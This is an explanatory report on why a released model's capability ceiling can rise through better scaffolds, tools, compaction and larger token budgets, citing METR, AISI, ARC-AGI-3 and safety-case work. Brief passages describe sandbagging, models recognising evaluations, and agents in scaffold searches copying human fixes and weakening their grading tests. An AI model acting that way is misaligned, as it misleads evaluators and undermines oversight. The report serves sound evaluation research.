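# Bounding what a released AI model can do with later scaffolds, tools and inference compute

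## What a capability claim at release has to cover

Before releasing a large language model, an AI developer usually tests whether the model can do certain dangerous things, such as helping a novice break into a power company's network. If the model scores below a limit set in advance, the developer announces the result and releases the model. This announcement is a capability claim, and governments, customers and outside researchers rely on such claims because few of them can run the tests themselves. After the release, other people write better software to run the model, connect it to new programs and spend more computing power on each task. The model can then do more than it could on release day, even though its weights (its internal numbers) haven't changed.

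OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a recent case of a company reporting that a model it released falls below a capability threshold. The safety document, published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, Astra and Sol, and OpenAI released both. OpenAI determined that Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol "does not reach the High threshold", in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Sol does cross the company's thresholds in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

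In the same month, Anthropic reported its judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams worked on hard biological problems with the model's help, and graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. The teams also had serious operational problems, some of which Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. Product surfaces can be fixed later without changing the weights.

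### One small task, step by step

By itself, a language model only reads a string of tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) and produces more tokens. To repair a server or write a program and run it, the model needs a scaffold, also called a harness, to pass its output to a computer and return the results. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the loop that executes the model's actions, the memory, the access to tools, and any calls to other models. A tool is an external program, service or device that the model can call.

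In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described a minimal scaffold with a short prompt and two tools, one for running Bash commands and one for running Python code. One of METR's test tasks was to build a simple web service to a written specification. A run on such a task might go like this. The scaffold sends the model about a thousand tokens that give the situation, the specification and the format for requesting an action. The model replies with a short plan and a command that writes the program to a file. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the text, and sends the whole text back. The model then asks to start the service, but a library is missing, and the scaffold sends back the error in the same way. The model installs the library, starts the service, sends it a test request, notices a wrong field in the response,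 corrects it and submits.

Now suppose the scaffold shortens long outputs and drops the line about the missing library. The model never sees what went wrong and may well fail, even though its weights are the same. METR ran into a version of this problem when an open-source agent it tried for comparison performed very poorly until METR improved its handling of long outputs and commands that hang.

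The run also uses tokens, and the token budget is the most an agent may use on one attempt. METR allowed 500,000 per task, counting everything the model read and wrote at each step. Because the model rereads the whole history at every step, long runs use up the budget quickly. If each step adds 500 tokens to the history, 200 of them written by the model, the budget runs out after 42 steps, and doubling it allows only 61. A scaffold that condenses old steps and keeps the history under 5,000 tokens would get roughly a hundred steps out of the original budget, or fewer once the tokens used for summaries are counted. An evaluator who compares scaffolds at only one budget, and budgets with only one scaffold, can therefore miss the combination that works.

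METR also built richer scaffolds. One added web browsing, file editing and vision. In another, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on human ratings, picked the best. Elicitation is the search through prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets for the best performance that the weights allow.

### The claim written out

For a single dangerous task X, a claim like the one about Sol comes to this:

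for every time t up to T, every scaffold s in S(t) and every budget b ≤ B(t): P(X | s, b) < θ

P(X | s, b) is the probability that the model does X when run in scaffold s with b tokens, and θ is the success rate at which the developer would start to call the model dangerous. S(t) is the set of scaffolds, including tools, available by time t. B(t) is the largest token budget that anyone who matters could pay for at time t, and T is the end of the period the claim has to cover. The weights do not appear because they stay fixed. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) changes them and is a separate source of gain.

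This is a universal negative. One pair (s, b) that gets above θ refutes it, and no number of failures proves it. Before release, the developer runs a few pairs and takes the best result, which shows that the model can do at least that well. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also treats a provider's evaluation as a lower bound, on the grounds that capability is "elicited, not intrinsic". The bibliometric study *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes a similar point about the academic literature, where most authors report what a model can do without describing how they elicited it. The study calls such a statement "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

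Test results also have sampling error. If an agent fails a task in all 30 runs, its true success rate in that configuration could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about untested scaffolds.

The sets S(t) and B(t) also need limits, or the claim is trivially false. If the tools can include a stronger model that can do X unaided, then even a very weak model can do X by passing the request along. If the budget has no limit, a model that finds a working solution once in a million attempts will almost certainly succeed within ten million, provided something can check the attempts. A usable ceiling claim is therefore that a model stays below some level of performance under every scaffold, tool set and budget in a stated class. Much of the argument over these claims is about the class. Under one company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating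 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the class depends on the attacker, and the company should extrapolate its elicitation resources to those of the people it worries about.

### Under-elicitation and later gain

Write C(t) for the highest success rate that anyone could get from the model at time t, over all of S(t) and all budgets up to B(t). Let m be the rate that the developer measured and t₀ the release date. The gap between the test result and what the model eventually does then splits in two:

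C(T) − m = [C(t₀) − m] + [C(T) − C(t₀)]

A model's measured rate at release can be lower than the rate someone later reaches for two reasons. The first is under-elicitation, where the evaluator missed capability that was already reachable on release day. The second is later gain from new scaffolds, new tools and cheaper tokens. Suppose a developer measures a rate of 5% and claims the model is below a 20% threshold, and somebody reaches 30% two years later. If the best possible rate on release day was 12%, the claim was true at release and became false later. If it was 25%, the claim was false from the start. An outsider who sees only the 5% and the 30% cannot tell which happened.

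More work before release can reduce under-elicitation but can't reliably eliminate it. METR's *autonomy evals guide* describes how evaluators can find and correct for spurious failures, which are failures with an easy fix, such as a badly formatted command. A small experienced team can hopefully do this within a month. METR concedes that the resulting capability estimate may still be too low, because some fixable weaknesses never show up as a specific failure that evaluators could spot. It may also be too high if evaluators dismiss a real failure as spurious.

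Too small a token budget also causes under-elicitation, and an evaluator who stops at the customary budget has no way to notice it. In 2024, METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a simulated cyber exercise that no model completed on a budget below 30 million tokens. If performance is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, even with that scaffold.

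A capability claim also has to account for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues judged in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement is now dated. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor had. A model would have to recognise a test before it could sandbag, though recognising a test is still a long way from deliberately failing it.

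The line between under-elicitation and later gain is not sharp. Suppose nobody had written a particular scaffold by release day, but all its parts were public and a good engineer could have put them together in a week. The scaffold could count as later gain because it did not exist at release, or as something the evaluator should have tried because it was easy to build. Goemans and colleagues hold that evaluators fall short when they put in less effort than the attacker could "reasonably foreseeably" manage.

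### Who produces the later gains

The developer can extend what a released model can do by adding memory, browsing and longer runs to its own products, without changing the weights. METR cited the developer's own improvements between rounds of testing as one reason for leaving a safety margin. With these changes, at least, the party that made the claim knows what has changed and can test again.

The many customers who reach the model through the developer's API write their own scaffolds and pay for their own budgets. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the cost of training a model like GPT-4, around $50 million in computing alone, with the often trivial cost of improving one afterwards. It concludes that a far wider range of people could improve a frontier model's abilities, perhaps in ways its developer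 did not foresee. The developer keeps some control in this case, because it can monitor inputs and outputs, limit how often a customer calls the model, and withdraw the model, which ends T.

Anyone who holds the weights escapes all of that. Some developers publish their weights, and other developers' weights might be stolen. The holder can run the model in any scaffold on as much hardware as they can get, and no one can recall the copies, so T has no end date. Goemans and colleagues therefore want more foresight in the risk modelling for an open model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* treats elicitation testing before release as a duty in that case, since the provider will have no control afterwards. It also concludes that restricting access is a rational hedge if a provider cannot bound what others will elicit.

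### The inability argument and where later gains enter it

Some developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries to get from test scores to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers there keep each one up to date until the plant closes. In the simplest version for AI, the inability argument, developers argue that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument that names a few capability red lines and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them.

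The template by Goemans and colleagues works out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks. Its main claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, they look for the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a system which cannot help there is unlikely to help with anything harder. In their worked example, a technical non-expert, perhaps a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim becomes that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years in the profession. Because nobody can test that directly, they substitute exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a target system, and they match each level of attacker to a score. The final claim, which can be measured, is that the system scores below the apprentice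 level in a given evaluation set-up.

Inferring the capability claim from the score requires a side-claim, labeled C7.x in the template, that there was no under-elicitation. This side-claim rests on C8.1, which rules out ordinary lack of effort, and C8.2, which rules out sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no evidence for their assumption that these are the only two ways to under-elicit a model.

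C8.1 covers later gains through the word "foreseeably". For evidence, the template has evaluators follow public rankings of AI agents and developer forums to see what others are doing with similar models. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this view is always partial and that some people have reasons to keep their improvements to themselves. They therefore propose setting the thresholds conservatively enough that a rise in real-world performance does not produce a dangerous capability.

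Rankings show an evaluator which scaffolds exist today, but the claim also covers next year's. The template provides for monitoring after release, revising the argument and taking the system offline in an emergency, but it ties these measures to novel kinds of attack. A better scaffold that makes a familiar attack easier falls in the template's other branch. A developer could extend the monitoring to cover it, and probably should. The attacker's $1,000 also buys more tokens as prices fall. It buys 200 million tokens at $5 per million and a billion at $1.

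Published safety cases can be vaguer than the template. Google DeepMind wrote an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six outside reviewers, after about four person-months of work, could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. The case also did not specify what observation would make it no longer valid. In the notation above, DeepMind left both S and T open. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so internal documents may contain some of these details. The omission is common, though, since at most a tenth of the 112 studies in the survey *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*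 (2026) tie their claims to monitoring once a system is in use.

A developer can try to defend a claim like OpenAI's about Sol against later gains in three ways. The first is a derived bound, an argument from the nature of the model or the task that no scaffold or budget in the stated class could get past θ. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues listed whether any such ceiling on the total improvement exists as an open question. The second is to estimate the ceiling by experiment, pushing scaffolds and budgets as far as money allows and extrapolating from there. AISI is working on ways to predict performance at high budgets from lower-budget runs. The third is to adopt a conventional margin and act as though the model were dangerous at some fixed distance below the real threshold. The conservative thresholds of Goemans and colleagues are one such margin. Its width has to come from someone's estimate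 of how large later gains will be, and the template gives no figure for that.

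## How scaffolds and tools raise the performance of a fixed model

How wide a safety margin should be depends on how much a better scaffold could improve a model's performance, which depends on why agents fail. Some failures come from the scaffold rather than the weights, and a better scaffold can fix them. For example, a scaffold may shorten an output and cut out the error that the model needed.

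Fixing even some of a model's mistakes can greatly raise its success rate on long tasks. For example, if a model gets each step of a 30-step task right 95% of the time and a single mistake ruins the run, it succeeds in about 21% of runs. If the scaffold adds a check that catches and fixes half of the mistakes, each step goes right 97.5% of the time and the success rate rises to about 47%. These figures are only an illustration, because in real runs mistakes cluster and agents recover from some of them.

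### What each part of a scaffold repairs

Agents can get stuck in the action loop, repeating a command that has just failed, rereading the same part of a file, or alternating between two broken edits. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes scaffolds that count repeated errors and, past some limit, make the model check its assumptions. Reasoning models, which write out private reasoning before they act, can also spend the whole allowance for a turn on reasoning and never issue an action. A good loop detects this, summarises the reasoning and prompts the model to continue.

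Some tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, supply something the weights lack. Others, such as a shell or a file editor, turn the model's text into changes on a computer. Small defects in this second kind can make a run fail, for example when an editor rejects a correct fix because of its format or a shell doesn't keep the working directory between two commands. A model that can run code can also write its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In a maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra (an earlier version of the GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's November system card) wrote a program to find its way, then programs for combat and for moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.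 More tools are not always better. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which models with large libraries of overlapping tools chose badly among them and did worse than models with a plain shell.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and long runs overflow it, so the scaffold has to drop or condense something. When OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3, it found that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the results of keeping the reasoning and condensing old history into a summary (compaction) instead of dropping it. The score on the public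 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but ARC Prize later ran a similar set-up on GPT-6 Astra and saw an even larger gain in points.

Compaction can also go wrong, for example when the summary leaves out a constraint the user gave at the start. Some scaffolds therefore keep a separate working memory of current subgoals, file locations and user constraints, and a second store of lessons from earlier tasks.

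A scaffold can also make the model write a plan before it acts, or keep a to-do list in view, so that it doesn't lose track of its goal during a long run. Plans also have drawbacks. METR (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, discovered only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

Agents often stop too early, sometimes without having tested or even changed anything. Shah and Kathrotia tried two remedies with Gemini 3.8 Flash on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on real software projects. The first was a written rule against finishing with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from a project not used in writing the rule, the number of runs that ended unverified rose from 3 to 6, a difference small enough that the rule may have had no effect. The second was code that blocked the agent from exiting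 until the changed files compiled and a test had succeeded. No run with that code ended unverified.

A scaffold can also call other models or more copies of the same one. In METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy advises on strategy, several propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated action, which protects the run against a single unlucky output. Extra copies also have their own context windows, so one can search a large codebase and send back a short answer without filling the main agent's window.

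### METR's experiment of 2024

METR made an early attempt to measure how much all this adds, using GPT-4. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing servers, optimising an unknown function and answering hard science questions, and gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task. In a simple scaffold, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. This gain came from further training, which changed the weights.

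METR then held the June 2023 weights fixed and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, then added its extra tools and finally the second model that rates eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure was uncertain by about six points either way and the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatically raising an agent's capability is not easy once the model has been competently trained for agency, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

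METR gave reasons why the gains it measured might be too high. It picked tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of the tasks it tried. Choosing tasks this way exaggerates differences between agents of about that ability. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% was probably too low and the gain from training too large.

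The reasons they might be too low matter more for a ceiling claim. Few of the tasks had much to do with dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's training may have left more easy gains in areas it had not optimised for. METR had tried a somewhat idiosyncratic set of techniques and left out many obvious ones. It could fine-tune the rating model only through OpenAI's restricted service, and thought full access to the weights might give much stronger results. The eight points are therefore best read as the gain one competent team got from one model in 2023 and early 2024.

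### Newer comparisons

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, runs each model in more than one scaffold and records both accuracy and cost. It usually compares a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100.

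They also asked whether the model or the scaffold explains more of the differences in score. A regression that predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run accounted for about 52% of the variance. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the regression more than adding that of the model. This result depends on the sample, because all 18 models were frontier models of their day. If the set had included much weaker models, the choice of model would probably have explained more of the variance.

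The same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, a specialised scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate and others worse. Any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order when the scaffold changed. But on ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold in which the model debugs its own work consistently made models cheaper and more accurate.

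Gundlach and colleagues note several limitations. The specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Every gain is measured against one general scaffold, and a weaker baseline would have made the other scaffolds look better. The data cannot separate the contributions of memory, tools and prompts, or show whether scaffolds have improved over time or have much room left to improve. Claude Opus also carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the team's guidance.

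In June 2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reported a controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, a planner, an actor and a rater worked in turn. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives results for the harder Level 2 questions. Crashed runs count as wrong answers in the scores and the first gap. The last column leaves out runs that a particular software fault spoiled.

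| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Gap between best and worst | Gap without the faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
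| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

Starace's headline figure is a 28-point gap for Opus 4.7, but the true gap could be smaller. A mismatch between Anthropic's API and its client software spoiled 314 runs, all in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting these runs as failures understates how well those scaffolds perform. Excluding them may overstate it, because the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, and questions that need a lot of fetching may be harder. The true gap seems likely to be between 14 and 28 points.

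The ReAct agent also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had no text editor and used a web browser instead of web search, so its column mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and differed only in structure. Haiku scored 20 points lower with the plan-then-execute scaffold than with the planner, actor and rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. Starace kept the models' reasoning modes off throughout to control costs, and explicit planning may help more under that restriction than in normal use.

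Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this held within the Claude family on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, both on games that are not on its public site. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. OpenAI had changed two similar settings for GPT-5.6 Sol.

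Those two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap persists when the setting is the same. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. On the games that both set-ups solved at the same reasoning setting, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total.

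ARC Prize reports two kinds of score. Scores from the Standard harness compare models under the same conditions, while scores from a developer's own harness show how well one model does with the context features built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9%, obtained with such features, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

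Only the higher result matters for a claim about the most a model can do. OpenAI's customers could already use retained reasoning and compaction as ordinary settings, so an evaluator who had stopped at 62.7% would have missed capability available on release day.

### Where a more elaborate scaffold added nothing

METR usually measures models in the ReAct or Triframe scaffolds. Critics have suspected that this understates what models can do in Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more engineering into. In February 2026, METR compared these scaffolds on time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long skilled humans take) that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

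METR resampled the results many times to see how often one scaffold beat the other. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in smaller checks on earlier models. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million per task barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

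METR notes several limits to this result. Its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were rough. GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did, though METR doubted that the difference would exceed a factor of two. The two products also mostly serve people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents ran alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, though no user was present.

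These results are consistent with the large effects above, because METR compared good scaffolds with other good scaffolds, while the ARC-AGI-3 comparison set a good one against one that discarded the model's reasoning. In METR's preliminary data, the better of its own two scaffolds also seems to depend on the model, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has data on whether the gains from scaffolding shrink over time. On SWE-bench, a larger set of the same kind of bug-fixing tasks, AISI compared the strongest model in a minimal ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers. The difference peaked in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Up to then, a new model in the minimal scaffold had not matched the best agent of the previous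 generation. The latest tests show signs that the two are converging, but AISI could not tell why. Scaffolds may matter less for newer models, the benchmark may be close to its maximum, or scaffold developers may not yet have caught up with the latest models. The two systems compared also need not contain the same model.

### Automated scaffold search

Engineers did most of the work of writing the scaffolds above, but an AI system can now do some of it. *Automated scaffold search* optimises the scaffold while keeping the weights fixed. *RRSI* (2026) describes the usual procedure: run the current scaffold on a set of tasks, summarise what happened, have a language model propose changed versions, test them on the same tasks, and continue from the best one.

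Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had models rewrite the scaffolds they were running in. After each round, their system groups the failed runs by cause. The model receives these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one recurring failure. The system tests every edit on the set of tasks the failures came from and on a second set whose runs it never shows the model. It accepts an edit only if neither score falls and at least one rises.

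On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5's pass rate on the second set rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, GLM-5's from 42.9% to 57.1%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's from 23.8% to 38.1%. These numbers probably overestimate performance on new tasks somewhat, because the second set was used to help decide which edits to keep. MiniMax gained 21 points there but only 7 on the tasks whose failures it had access to, which also suggests some luck. Still, all three models improved on both sets of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on two other benchmarks. The repairs differed by model. MiniMax got a rule to create required output files earlier and stop unproductive loops, Qwen got a check for missing software before starting, and GLM-5 got a way to keep its settings between shell commands.

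The main weakness of such searches is that they adapt to their practice tasks. Shah and Kathrotia report that in the *RRSI* experiments an unrestricted search got the highest score on its practice tasks, but brought almost no gain on different benchmarks and more than doubled the tokens used per task. Searches also exploit flaws in the test. Agents have copied the human fix from a project's version history and weakened the tests meant to judge them. A gain from automated search is therefore convincing only if researchers measure it on fresh tasks and the agent cannot access the grading.

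Shah and Kathrotia took those precautions in a small test. They started from a 142-line scaffold limited to 12 turns and improved it with a search that changed one part at a time and kept only edits that passed validation. On 40 unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 5% to 40%, while the tokens used per task fell from about 115,000 to 47,000. Running the original scaffold three times and keeping the most promising attempt still solved 5%, because the context overflowed in the same way each time. Without further tuning, the improved scaffold also raised the success rate of Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model, from 10% to 37.5%.

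The starting scaffold was crude and held models back, since even a stronger model solved only 10% in it. The eightfold gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a search could improve a scaffold that skilled engineers had already tuned. But the whole search took only 100 runs, so a crude scaffold can be improved with little effort. Shah and Kathrotia also cite experiments in which mid-sized models proposed scaffold changes about as good as those from frontier models. Anyone with an open-weight model can therefore run such a search without access to a better one. Evaluators can also run one before release, and a developer that has not done so has a weaker case for having ruled out lack of effort as the reason for a model's poor performance.

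### What decides the size of the gain

How much a scaffold helps depends heavily on the type of task. It can add little when a question is short and the prompt contains all the information needed. Shah and Kathrotia interpret the evidence as showing that extra structure mainly makes up for gaps in weaker models on short tasks, while on long tasks it lets strong models finish work they could not finish alone. Opus 4.7's small gap on easy GAIA questions and large gap on harder ones fits this, as does ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to remember what it learned many moves ago. Very weak models may be unable to use the extra structure at all. Haiku's score on the easier questions fell from 46% to 23% when it had to carry out a plan written in advance. Scaffolds seem to help most when capable models work on long tasks, and the capabilities that worry developers most, such as carrying out a cyberattack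 from start to finish, involve such models and tasks.

A scaffold can repair a mistake only if some feedback reveals it. Software has compilers and tests, and a game shows its new state after every move. In 2024 METR couldn't fairly test two well-known scaffolds, Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search, because they assume that the agent can submit several times and learn the result of each attempt, which METR's tasks did not allow. Agents can also waste scarce feedback. In one of METR's 2026 tasks the agent could query a function only a limited number of times, and in several runs Opus 4.5 in Claude Code spent most of its queries in a script that never printed the answers. Feedback from laboratory work is slow and expensive, so scaffold gains measured on code may overstate what the same methods would add there. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of these experiments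 tested it.

A capable agent probably gains less from elaborate additions to a scaffold that suits it, but can lose a great deal in one that doesn't. In METR's 2024 experiment, training added 25 points and scaffold work 8. That result, METR's 2026 null result and AISI's signs of convergence all suggest that a model that has learned to plan, use tools and check its work needs less help from outside. Yet one of the largest gaps between scaffolds, on ARC-AGI-3, belongs to one of the most advanced agents. OpenAI says this is because it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view and with compaction, so a scaffold that removes both puts the model in a situation it has not trained for. Claude Code did exceptionally well on one of Gundlach and colleagues' benchmarks, and they speculate that Anthropic may gain in a similar way from training Claude inside it, though their data can't confirm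 this. If the evaluator tested a model in an unsuitable scaffold, outsiders can recover the lost performance by switching to a suitable one.

Evaluators can read failed runs to get some idea of whether the scaffold or the model caused the failure. Shah and Kathrotia attribute a failure to the scaffold if the model had identified the right fix in its reasoning, or solved the task on another try, but the run broke down on a rejected edit, a lost constraint or an early exit. They attribute it to the model if the tools worked, the context stayed intact and every attempt still failed on the substance of the problem. A release report could state the share of failures attributed to each, and a large scaffold share would be a warning that the score will rise. Some failures attributed to the model can also disappear later, because a better database or solver can make up for gaps in knowledge or errors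 in calculation.

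## How more inference compute raises performance

With the weights and scaffold fixed, a user can still get better results by using more tokens on a task. They can do this in parallel, by starting the task afresh many times and keeping an attempt that worked, or serially, by letting a single attempt run for longer. Performance can level off with one method and keep improving with the other, so a claim about larger token budgets has to cover both.

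### Many independent attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds on a fraction p = 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. For small p, it takes about 3/p attempts to reach 95%, so a model with a success rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000. When p is 1%, an evaluator who makes 30 attempts will see no successes about three times out of four, and could report 0% for a task that someone with 300 attempts would very probably complete.

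Best-of-N, keeping the best of N attempts, works only if someone can recognise a success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a person with 300 answers and no way to check them can only pick one at random, and that answer is right 1% of the time. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones helps, but only about half the answers it accepts are correct.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, comes close to a perfect checker, but it can make the task much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a geometry problem that an OpenAI model resolved. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked. When checking requires laboratory work, 300 attempts also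 cost far more than the tokens used to generate them.

The formula also breaks when attempts fail for the same reason. Attempts share the same weights, and usually the same prompt, scaffold and tools, so if the model misreads the task or lacks a fact it needs, the 300th attempt is likely to fail as the first did. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI let models submit answers repeatedly and, in one version of the test, told them each time whether the answer was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, 31% of these runs ended because the model had submitted essentially the same wrong answer at least three times in a row, and only 0.3% ended because the tokens ran out. The model could see its earlier answers, so attempts started from scratch would probably vary more.

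Even when attempts are independent, the average score rises much more slowly than the formula suggests if p differs greatly between tasks. Suppose a model scores 1% on a benchmark with one attempt per task. If p is 1% on every task, 100 attempts raise the score to 63%. If p is 20% on one task in twenty and zero on the rest, 100 attempts raise it to 5%, and further attempts cannot raise it higher. An evaluator who makes only one attempt at each task cannot tell these two cases apart.

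Real benchmarks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, ranges from one in a million to near certainty, with equal numbers of tasks in each tenfold band. The average score is then about 7% with one attempt, 21% with ten, 38% with a hundred and 54% with a thousand. A single task goes from unlikely to likely to be solved as the number of attempts, N, passes 1/p, but each tenfold increase in N makes only one more band of tasks likely to be solved. The average therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of N.

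### Astra and the Erdős problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised the conjectures, and all were still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

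A metering error also gave Astra a larger budget than intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the scaffold charged its tokens at the rates of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. In the same run, Astra solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it exceeded the limit. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solved problems from two to three with the same weights and scaffold. Astra might have spent its budget differently, though, if the scaffold had shown it the true amount left.

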